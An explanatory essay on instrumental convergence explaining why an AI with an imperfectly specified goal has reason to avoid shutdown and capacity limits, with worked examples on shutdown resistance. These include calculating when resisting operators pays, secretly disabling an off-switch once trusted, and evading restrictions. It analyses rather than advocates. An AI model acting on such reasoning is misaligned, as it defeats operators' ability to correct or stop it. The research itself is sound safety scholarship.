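# Why an AI with an imperfectly specified goal has reason to stay on and keep its full capacity

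## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and keeping computing power, money and tools. It matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, because people rely on being able to switch a machine off, slow it down or cut its access when they dislike what it does. A machine that chooses its actions to achieve an objective will usually achieve less of it after such an intervention. If the objective is also not quite what people want, the machine has a reason to resist them when they need to intervene. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell gave this argument its usual form between 2007 and 2019, mostly using examples of imaginary robots that play chess or fetch coffee.

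### The terms and the argument

A *goal-directed agent* is a system whose behaviour can be described as choosing actions to achieve an objective. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations and plays the move most likely to win is goal-directed, unlike a printed book of openings. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. In chess, it might give 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. *Expected utility* is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. A move with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to a certain draw.

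An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve a final goal. For a chess robot, winning games is a final goal, and earning money to pay a chess tutor is an instrumental one.

An objective is *misspecified* when it differs from what the designers or users want, because something was left out, weighted wrongly or learned badly. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a corporation whose AI server has learned a model of society too complex for any human to understand. The chief executive cannot direct the server in detail, and so tells it to maximise profits. Most people given that order would balance it against rules against killing and stealing. The server considers only how the legal penalties for such acts would reduce profits, and it commits them wherever it can calculate a way around the penalties.

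Two more words cover what people might take away. An agent's *capacity* is the running time, computing power, memory, skills, tools and permissions it can use, and a *restriction* is any limit on capacity, from a cap on computing power to complete shutdown. The argument then runs:

1. The agent chooses whichever available action has the highest expected utility by its own objective.
2. A restriction usually lowers the expected utility the agent can reach, since the best of fewer options cannot beat the best of more.
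3. The agent's objective differs from what people want, so people will sometimes have good reason to restrict it.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid restrictions that people have good reason to impose.

Maximising an objective is enough to give the agent a reason to avoid restrictions. That reason becomes a problem when the objective is misspecified, because people will then sometimes be right to switch the agent off when doing so makes it do worse by its own objective. The conclusion is only that the agent has *a* reason to avoid restrictions, which other reasons may outweigh.

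### From the chess robot to the coffee

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, and in March he presented it in Memphis in a ten-minute talk, whose transcript he later posted (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*). Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had just suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines than about military robots. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot, unless designed with great care, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. His reason for the resistance was that a robot plays no more chess once it is turned off, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen.

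Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That leaves room for a designer to counteract them, but in the talk he doubted that this could be done from outside. His example was trying to stop a system from improving itself. He expected a capable system to treat any barrier as another problem to solve. Even if it had a built-in revulsion against changing its own code, he thought it would just build a second machine to do the forbidden work.

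In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) took the chess robot example further. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it gains by killing the roboticist, and a utility function about chess doesn't penalize murder. He also extended the reasoning from survival to capacity. The robot also loses if it is damaged or robbed, so it has reason to harden its hardware and keep redundant copies of its data in several places. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a line about chess that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends, and complained that very smart people still disputed it.

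Part of what they disputed is open to dispute, but it lies in the first premise, that an AI will maximise expected utility, which the nephew's version takes for granted. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro supported this premise with a theorem from economics that an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, giving up resources for nothing it values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each trip, and end where they began. A system that can rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them.

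Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less convinced by this step. He notes that a bookmaker can arrange bets that ruin an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by staying incoherent and saves itself some effort. That seems right, and it means a given system may or may not fit the first premise, which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's forecast that almost every powerful system will come to fit it.

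Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. Certain instrumental values, he wrote, make an agent more likely to succeed across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. (How wide the range is became a question for later theorists, who tried to count the goals.) He found such values in five categories:

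- *Self-preservation.* An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for it by still being there.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- *Technological perfection.* More efficient methods get more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
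- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal, if only to double-check that the agent has achieved it.

Each item on the list has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and one that finds resources hard to gather may gain too little to justify the effort. Most of the list also concerns getting more, whereas a restriction takes away what an agent already has. The same reasoning applies to restrictions, if anything more strongly. When each extra unit of computing power helps less than the one before, an agent loses more by giving up one unit than it would gain by adding one.

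The same paper's second thesis, orthogonality, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This modestly supports the third premise, because it implies that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous won't necessarily want the right things.

Bostrom's illustrations are machines that calculate digits of pi or make paperclips without end, but Russell's argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) doesn't depend on such absurd goals. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that the danger comes simply from the ability to make good decisions. In the passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, he observes that the utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire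 resources.

Russell's best-known version, which he sets out in lecture slides, is that a robot must fetch the coffee, can't fetch it if it's dead, and so must disable its off-switch. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a more exact version from his public exchange with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. It uses a toy Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the chances of each result and the reward. The only reward is for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button.

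### Why the argument needs no wish to live

Russell added that the toy agent has no hatred, emotions, desire for power or survival instinct. Evolved animals fear death because ancestors that avoided it left more offspring, but the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines having the same fear. It holds that an agent has reason to stay on only because doing so helps it achieve its goal. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper on when an agent would let a person turn it off, attributes the incentive to expected-utility maximisation and says it is "not caused by a built-in instinct". Some people have argued that natural selection among AI systems could breed selfish ones, but that is a separate argument, as even Human Progress' sceptical article *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* recognises.

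We can check this by changing the goal. If the robot's final goal were to turn itself off, which is one of Omohundro's own "perverse" cases, it would lose its reason to stay on, whereas a real fear of death would remain.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such goals because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. Filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans, but nobody speaks of a drive to file one.

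Hibbard also objects to Bostrom's word "goal". In his mathematical framework, an agent chooses every action to maximise the sum of its future utilities, with later ones discounted, and it has no goals beyond the utility function. If it seizes a computer or deceives a user, it does so because that action scores well. He prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions", because "drives" and "goals" suggest forces that work independently of the utility function and even against it. On Hibbard's account, a better utility function is the whole remedy. The agent spies and lies only where doing so raises expected utility, so a function that gives higher utility to histories without spying and lying removes the reason for both. A better function might not help if independent forces were also at work. Hibbard is right about the mathematics, but "instrumental goal" is still a handy phrase for something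 an agent pursues over many steps, such as saving money, provided one remembers that the agent will drop it as soon as pursuing it stops raising expected utility.

### Four things that come apart

Discussions of AI "self-preservation" often fail to distinguish between staying on, keeping full capacity, keeping one's goal unchanged, and gaining power over others. The chess robot has a reason to do all four, which may be why they get confused, but a system can pursue one without the others.

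An agent can stay on without keeping its full capacity. A cap on computing power, for example, leaves a chess-playing robot running but makes it play worse. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

Keeping the goal can matter more than staying on. Software can copy itself exactly, so a program may lose nothing by the standard of its own goal when one copy stops, as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running. Bostrom therefore calls goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to leave the stronger one in charge. But survival can also come first. Omohundro expects a military system facing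 defeat to accept changes that preserve some of its original goals rather than be completely destroyed.

Seeking power over others is also different from keeping one's own options open. In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program for the board game Othello that learned how much weight to give various features of a position. It improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that nobody in his university department could beat it, and human players often had only one or two legal moves. The program could raise that difference by keeping its own options or by removing its opponent's. In Othello these go together because one side's loss is the other's gain. But a robot guarding its battery in an empty laboratory has options to protect and nobody to dominate, so evidence that a system protects its running time is not by itself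 evidence that it seeks control over people.

### An incentive, a disposition and an act

An agent's incentives depend on its objective and its situation. Suppose that in Russell's toy world the coffee is worth 1, and there is a 5% chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way. Pressing the button that prevents this raises expected utility from 0.95 to 1. This gain of 0.05 is the *instrumental pressure*, the expected utility an agent would gain by avoiding a restriction, before subtracting any utility lost in avoiding it. If the designers attach a penalty of 0.1 to pressing the button, the pressure is still 0.05, but the robot leaves the button alone. Russell's result holds when pressing the button loses less utility than it gains.

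A disposition is a pattern in what a system would do across many situations. An incentive to avoid shutdown need not produce a disposition to avoid it, because the system also has to represent the threat. Hibbard points out that his basic mathematical framework leaves the threat out, because its equations describe an agent that goes on acting and cannot die or break down. An agent that planned strictly by those equations could not account for its own shutdown, however much it stood to lose. A disposition may also never lead to an act such as *shutdown resistance* (behaviour that prevents, delays or undoes a shutdown) if nobody tries to switch the system off or it has no means of interfering.

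In the founding texts, Omohundro and Bostrom move rather freely between these levels. In 2008 Omohundro described drives as tendencies that will be "present"; in 2013 he described them as tendencies that "will be acted upon" unless something contradicts them. Bostrom moves from what would help an agent to what many agents are likely to pursue, on the grounds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He adds that even an agent that recognises its instrumental reasons may act on them in ways nobody foresaw. It is also unsafe to infer from a program's behaviour that it had such a reason. A program can fail to shut down because of an ordinary software fault, or because it imitates stories in which robots refuse, even if staying on does not serve its objective.

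## Why does a restriction lower what an agent can expect to achieve?

The argument's second premise was that a restriction *usually* lowers the expected utility an agent can reach. Taking options away never raises the best expected utility an agent can get, and lowers it only if the agent loses every option it would have ranked best. A chess robot that never prints anything loses nothing when someone unplugs its printer, so the stronger claim people often make, that any restriction leaves an agent worse off by its own objective, is false.

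### The best of fewer options

Suppose an agent chooses from a finite list of plans and a restriction removes some of them. Every remaining plan was already available, so the best remaining plan can't be better than the best original one. The agent does strictly worse if the restriction removes every top-ranked plan, and otherwise it loses nothing.

A restriction is *binding* if it lowers the value of the best plan available to the agent. If a robot has three plans worth 8, 8 and 5, it can lose one of the plans worth 8 and still achieve 8 with the other. If it loses both, the most it can achieve falls by 3, to 5.

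The proof requires that a restriction only removes plans and leaves the others unchanged. Many limits do this. A half-speed limit gives a robot no new plans, because at full speed it could already pause every other second. Withholding information also only removes plans, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as if it had not learned it. Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that shutdown also meets the requirement if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and it already had that option while it was running.

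Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) reach the same condition by analyzing resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent acts in several regions of a universe, and resources from one region can make new actions possible in another. Extra resources are "never detrimental", but they help only if the agent's best strategy includes an action that needs them.

Their toy example shows when a restriction lowers what an agent can achieve. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about some region, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits, provided there were enough 0s elsewhere at the start. But if every bit elsewhere were already a 1, the agent would have no use for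 the energy, so barring it from that region would not lower what it could achieve.

Tarsney separates limits that hurt some agents from limits that hurt all of them. For example, a robot that serves coffee, tea or water might, at full capacity, be able to give any one drink a 50% chance of arriving and each of the others 25%. If a restriction takes away only its ability to favour tea, only a robot that likes tea best loses. If a restriction leaves it with a one-in-three chance of each drink, every robot loses unless it is indifferent between all three, because it can no longer shift probability from drinks it likes less to drinks it likes more.

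A robot that loses this way will also take risks to avoid the loss. Suppose it values coffee at 1 and the other drinks at 0. Full capacity is worth 1/2 to it and the restricted position 1/3, so to keep its full capacity it would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending with no coffee.

All of this is close to trivial, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow complained about a similar definition of power. If an ability has no drawbacks, having it can't make an agent worse off. Tarsney replies that an elementary result can still be useful, but concedes that one action rarely leaves an agent with strictly more options than another, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. The proof therefore establishes the direction in which a pure loss of options changes what an agent can expect to achieve, but the size of the change depends on the agent's goal.

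### From sixteen units to none

Suppose an agent has 16 units of computing power and achieves 10 times the square root of the number of units it can use. With all 16, it achieves 40. The table shows what it achieves under tighter limits and what it would gain at each limit from one more unit.

| Units available | Attainment | Loss from the limit | Gain from one more unit | Loss if 20 is all the goal needs |
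|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 30 | 10 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0 (shutdown) | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Taking away the first seven units lowers what the agent can expect to achieve by 10 in total, and taking away the last four lowers it by 20. The closer a limit comes to shutdown, the more each further unit matters. So an agent can have a weak reason to avoid a mild cap and a strong reason to avoid being switched off, even though both reasons follow from the same goal.

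The last column describes a less ambitious agent, for which 20 is as good as 40. It might have to sort a fixed pile of documents, a job that 4 units can finish. Every cap of 4 or more then costs it nothing, though shutdown still costs it everything it would have achieved. (Some safety designs rely on bounded goals of this kind.)

A modest goal weakens the reason to keep spare capacity but doesn't always remove it, because the agent may be unsure how much it will need. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pile is harder than it looks, so that 4 units would achieve only 10. A cap of 4 then lowers what the agent can expect to achieve by 1, so spare capacity has some value as a reserve. Tarsney makes a related point about what he calls "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best. They mainly want power to protect themselves against a few terrible outcomes, whereas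 "hard to please" agents want power to bring about the few outcomes they consider good.

Charging an agent for resources can also make a limit harmless. If the agent pays 2 for each unit of computing power, it does best with 6 units, for a net attainment of about 12.5. A cap of 9 then has no effect, and a cap of 4 lowers its net attainment by only about 0.5. An agent that pays for its resources therefore has less reason to object to a limit than one that gets them free.

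### How far ahead the agent looks

A restriction may also be uncertain. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step it runs, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. With no risk of shutdown, the value of its future is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the agent also has a 1% chance of being shut down after each step, it has a 99% chance of collecting the second reward. That reward already counted for 0.99, so it is now worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Each later reward is worth 0.9801 times the one before it, so the total falls to 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50, which is half what it would be without the risk of shutdown.

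The result depends heavily on patience:

| Discount factor | Value with no shutdown risk | Value with a 1% risk per step | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

With a 1% risk at each step, the agent lasts only about 100 steps on average, so the value cannot rise above 100 however patient the agent is. The most patient agents therefore have by far the most to gain from removing the risk.

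An agent with a single short task loses much less from this risk. If the task takes ten steps and has value only when finished, an agent with a 0.99 chance of surviving each step has a 0.99^10, or about 0.90, chance of finishing. The risk lowers the task's expected value by just under 10%. For a task of a hundred steps, the reduction would be 63%.

A long horizon gives an agent more instrumental reason to get around a restriction, and also more time to do it. In the second essay (2025) of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into anyone's machines and then put them to use.

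### When resisting pays

In the computing example, the instrumental pressure equals the loss from the limit, which is 10 for the cap of 9, 20 for the cap of 4, and 40 for shutdown. Whether resisting is the agent's best choice depends on what it would give up to resist, its chance of success, and what happens if it fails.

Suppose the operators switch the agent off whenever they catch it resisting. If it resists, it gets 40 with probability *q* and otherwise 0, so resisting is worth 40*q* on average. Accepting the cap of 9 is worth 30, so the agent gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 75%. For the cap of 4, the chance must be above 50%. If the operators are about to shut the agent down anyway, accepting is worth 0, so any chance of success makes resisting the better choice.

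An agent under a cap also has more reason to comply than one facing shutdown, because it still has something to lose if resistance fails. If resisting uses up 5 units of utility whether or not it works, it is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 87.5% against the cap of 9, 62.5% against the cap of 4 and 12.5% against shutdown. Operators therefore give a system a reason to comply when they leave it running at reduced capacity, and they remove that reason if they announce a shutdown it still has time to prevent.

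Carlsmith names four quantities in this comparison. An agent's *satisfaction* is how good it finds the option of not resisting, and its *ambition* is how much it values what success would bring. Its *inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and its *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing. He imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of escaping with $10 million to a life on the run, and would have to lie and steal to do it. Almost anyone has some use for $10 million, but she may not try, because she may like her job, hate lying, or fear prison more than she wants the money. Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left this comparison too vague, and he is right that an incentive on one side of it doesn't determine what the agent will do.

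Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point against the usual argument from self-preservation. An agent may have many final goals. Even if staying on would serve one of them, it may not serve all of them taken together, because another goal, such as respecting what people prefer, may count against it. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know what its goals are and how much weight each has.

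Those weights matter because an agent will override a scruple if it gains enough by doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of this in their model. Suppose the agent cares about a region, but the region's best and worst possible states differ by at most 5 units of utility. If the region's resources would raise the utility the agent can achieve elsewhere by more than 5, every best strategy includes taking some of them. A mild dislike of interfering with people's servers would therefore protect the servers only when the agent had little to gain from them.

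### Goals that stopping serves

The argument so far doesn't guarantee that running is worth more to an agent than stopping. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an agent's objective favours staying on when the expected value of continuing is higher than that of accepting interruption, after counting all the downsides of each. Stopping can be worth more if the task is finished, if another system will take it over, or if the objective itself favours stopping when an authorised person asks.

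Whether an agent prefers to stay on can depend on where its designers set the zero of its reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes and does nothing, and show that for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has some way to get more than 0, it will never take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can.

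This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward usually changes nothing. An agent that prefers 0.6 to 0.3 will still prefer −0.4 to −0.7 after 1 is subtracted from each. But being switched off still gives a reward of 0, so it moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The same thing can happen when designers deduct 1 point per step to make a robot work faster. If the job takes ten steps and finishing is worth 20 points, the robot has a reason to stay on, but if finishing is worth only 5, it does better by being switched off at once.

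Elliott Thornley proved a theorem, which Thorstad restates, about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. It assumes that the agent's preferences meet some standard conditions and that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. The agent will then try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen while it runs, and try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. So an agent that wants to stop isn't automatically safe, since it may interfere with its button too.

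The LessWrong Wiki mentions two milder cases: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. A cap on computing power doesn't hinder the first and may even help the second.

A designer can spoil such a goal by rewarding progress towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that people want to shut down, but that has been trained to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. Suppose it gets 1 point for pressing its own off-switch and 0.1 for every step it takes towards the switch. If it walks forwards and backwards forever, it collects 0.1 on every other step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth about 5, so it never presses the switch. This agent values being on more directly than Russell's coffee robot does, because it is rewarded for the approach itself and needs no further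 goal to make staying on worthwhile.

### Goals that someone else will achieve

An agent also has little to lose if its goal will be achieved without further action from it. For example, an agent that had to deliver a letter may have already posted it. Similarly, Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, but their young hatch anyway.

More often, another system takes over the work. The pressure is then what the agent would achieve minus what its successor would. Suppose an agent with 16 units would achieve 40, and the operators plan to replace it with a system that has 25 units and the same goal, which would achieve 50. Staying in place would leave the old agent 10 worse off by its own objective.

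The exception applies only if the successor has the same goal and the agent believes that it does. This limits the exception in the cases that worry people most. When operators replace a system because they dislike what it is trying to do, they choose a successor that will try to do something else, so the old system has no reason to count the successor's achievements as its own.

### When more options are a burden

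The proof left out the time and effort that real agents spend comparing their options, and the mistakes they make. Suppose the value of each plan is a random number between 0 and 1, and that examining a plan takes 0.05 off the agent's final result. The best of three plans is worth 0.75 on average and the best of ten about 0.91. After these deductions, an agent that examines three plans is left with 0.60 on average, and one that examines ten with only about 0.41.

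A longer list of plans harms the agent only if it has to read all of it. If it can look at three plans and ignore the other seven, those seven do no harm. I think software can usually do this, because leaving a tool unused takes almost no effort, though an assistant with thousands of tools may have to spend effort working out which ones to ignore.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. If an agent has a safe plan worth 10 and gains access to a second plan that is worth 0 but looks better to it one time in twenty, its average result falls to 9.5. A restriction that blocked the second plan would therefore help it. People leave their credit cards at home for this reason, and an agent that knew how often it went wrong could have the same reason to welcome a limit. But while it is making the mistake, it ranks the worthless plan first and sees the restriction as a loss.

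Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems don't cover agents with limited powers of reasoning. Their agent finds the best strategy however complicated it is, whereas a real system might never discover that a particular resource would help. They expect that a sufficiently powerful system would take the same resources if it could work out how, even if it only roughly maximised expected utility. That is plausible, but it leaves open how powerful the system would have to be.

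### Limits that earn trust

The most important exception is when other people give a system more resources because it is restricted. Suppose operators will give 16 units of computing power to a system they can switch off and only 4 to a system they can't. There is a 5% chance that they will use the switch before the system achieves anything. The system can expect to achieve 0.95 × 40 = 38 with a working switch, but only 20 without one.

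This is in a way a counterexample to the proof, which compared a longer and a shorter list of plans while the rest of the world stayed the same. Here the operators decide how much to give the system after looking at what it can do, so removing one of its options changes the value of the others. Similarly, a borrower whom no court could force to repay would struggle to get a loan, so they gain from a law that removes the option of keeping the money. "No restriction raises attainment" is therefore true of an agent dealing with a fixed environment, but can be false when others respond to the restriction.

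If the system can bind itself, accepting the switch is one of its available plans, and the best one. A system that can't make a credible promise needs someone else to impose the limit. In both cases it has an instrumental reason to comply, the same kind of reason it has to resist in other circumstances. A company's AI that accepts monitoring may gain more users and permissions, and stay in use longer, than a rival that evades it.

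In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking the same resources by force. They discuss Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who argued that capable machines would tend to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. They find Waser's view reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

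A commenter on the LessWrong post *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking* objects that arguments of this sort would also apply to people, who don't fully share one another's values, yet most people never try to overpower their neighbours. The commenter adds that a takeover can be possible, and even easy, without being rational. The comparison is a good reason not to infer violence from different goals alone. It is weaker evidence about a system with far more power than anyone around it, because people live among others of roughly equal strength who can punish them.

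An agent that complies only as a means to its goal will therefore stop complying when evasion serves that goal better. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats human override as a loss that an agent will limit by compliance or evasion, whichever leaves it better off. Once the system that accepted the off-switch has its 16 units, secretly disabling the switch would raise its expected attainment from 38 to 40 if the operators never found out. If they did, they would cut it back to 4 units and it would achieve 20. The system therefore expects to achieve more by tampering if it puts the chance of discovery below 10%, and an operator who had seen only its good behaviour up to that point could not tell what estimate it had made.

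## What difference does imperfect alignment make?

Even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose objective ranks outcomes exactly as people do, has an instrumental reason to stay on. If it is close to curing a disease, being accidentally unplugged would stop it from finding a cure that both it and people want, so it has a reason to guard its power cable. But when stopping would be better for people, an aligned agent also prefers to stop. An agent with a misspecified objective has the same reason to guard the cable, but may keep guarding it when people need to unplug the agent.

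### A pump that ignores the river

Suppose an AI controls the pumps that irrigate a valley. Its objective counts the crop, which is worth 10 every year, but not the harm to the river that supplies the water. In a wet year, pumping does 2 units of harm to the river, so its true value is 8. In a dry year it does 30 units of harm, so its true value is −20. Three years in ten are dry, and a year with the pumps off is worth 0.

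If nobody can stop the pumps, a year of pumping has an expected true value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−20) = −0.4, and the valley would be better off without the controller. If people can switch the controller off in dry years, the expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6. The switch therefore raises the expected value by 6 a year.

The controller scores 10 a year by its own objective if left alone and 7 on average if people use the switch. If someone reaches for the switch in a dry year, the instrumental pressure is 10, so the controller would give up as much as 10 to keep pumping, even though pumping makes people 20 worse off. An aligned controller would give up as much as 8 to prevent a mistaken shutdown in a wet year, but in a dry year its objective favors being off.

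A misaligned controller can still agree with people about when it should be switched off. If it counts half the harm to the river, it scores a dry year at 10 − 15 = −5 and prefers to stop, as people do. It prefers to keep pumping only if it counts less than a third of the harm. If it counts a quarter, it scores a dry year at 2.5 and will resist shutdown only if doing so lowers its score by less than 2.5. So whether misalignment leads to a conflict over shutdown depends on how large the error is and what it concerns.

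### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of an objective does serious harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give a robot a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

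Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Because well-being is very hard to measure, and diversity is not easy either, the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

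| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot makes people better off, because a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue is worth less to people than the diversity lost, but the proxy keeps rising, so the robot continues and leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

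The last row illustrates the paper's first theorem. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If any diversity were left, the robot could trade it for slightly more revenue, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this follows from diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less to people's welfare relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. However bad a state we choose, if that attribute's minimum is low enough, the robot eventually makes the world worse than that, whichever attributes the proxy mentions.

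The second condition is easy to overlook. In the example the floors are at 0, so the damage stops at 14.1, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. The theorem also describes the outcome if the robot optimises to the end, and someone who stopped it midway would only have benefited from it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, of two, is to make the robot leave unchanged everything the proxy doesn't mention, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain for people. This is difficult because designers would have to protect a long list of things they haven't managed to write down.

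The second approach is for people to change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. By itself this guarantees almost nothing. A robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a little revenue before the first check, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The paper therefore also assumes that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. At each step, people name the attributes that would currently do them the most good for the resources used. Each step leaves them better off, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. In the example, they would name revenue and engagement first and stop the robot when all four attributes reached 5.

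Here the robot has a reason to resist being stopped. At the midpoint its proxy stands at 10 and could still reach 14.1, so the instrumental pressure against stopping it is 4.1. This pressure has no effect in the model, which assumes that the robot stops when people send the off signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do say that designers must keep the robot from hindering people's adjustments to the proxy. So their second remedy for a misspecified objective works only if something else deals with the resistance that such an objective encourages.

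### Pushing a wrong goal to the limit

How might a misspecified goal lead to the worst outcome of all? Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They call it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they set out for it has four premises:

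1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. Unless something constrains the agent, a misspecified goal gives it a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, since people need their bodies and their environment to live. They would also object long before that point, which might give the agent a reason to get rid of them first.
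4. Restrictions on what the agent can do will fail if it is powerful enough.

The example for the fourth premise is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a person into acting for it, or build a second robot without those orders. It could rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the circle. It might also find a trick its designers never thought of.

The second premise is also true of a well-specified goal, since an aligned agent can use resources too. But an aligned agent gives the damage this causes its full weight. An imperfect specification may give it slightly too little weight or none at all, and we can't tell which from the first premise. The argument depends instead on the agent pushing its goal to the extreme, where even a small error might matter a great deal. Kovarik and colleagues say that the hypothesis concerns only this limit. It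 doesn't specify how much optimisation would be too much, and they allow that no real system may ever reach that point.

They also explain why nobody has settled the matter with a proof. A model for testing this argument can't treat "harm" or "well-being" as ready-made quantities. It may also have to make the restriction part of the world the agent acts in, so that the agent can tamper with it. By these standards Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is too simple, because it represents well-being as a number and its off signal always works. A model that met every condition might be too complicated to solve, and an experiment might require building the dangerous system first.

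### When the goal is right but the agent is too sure of itself

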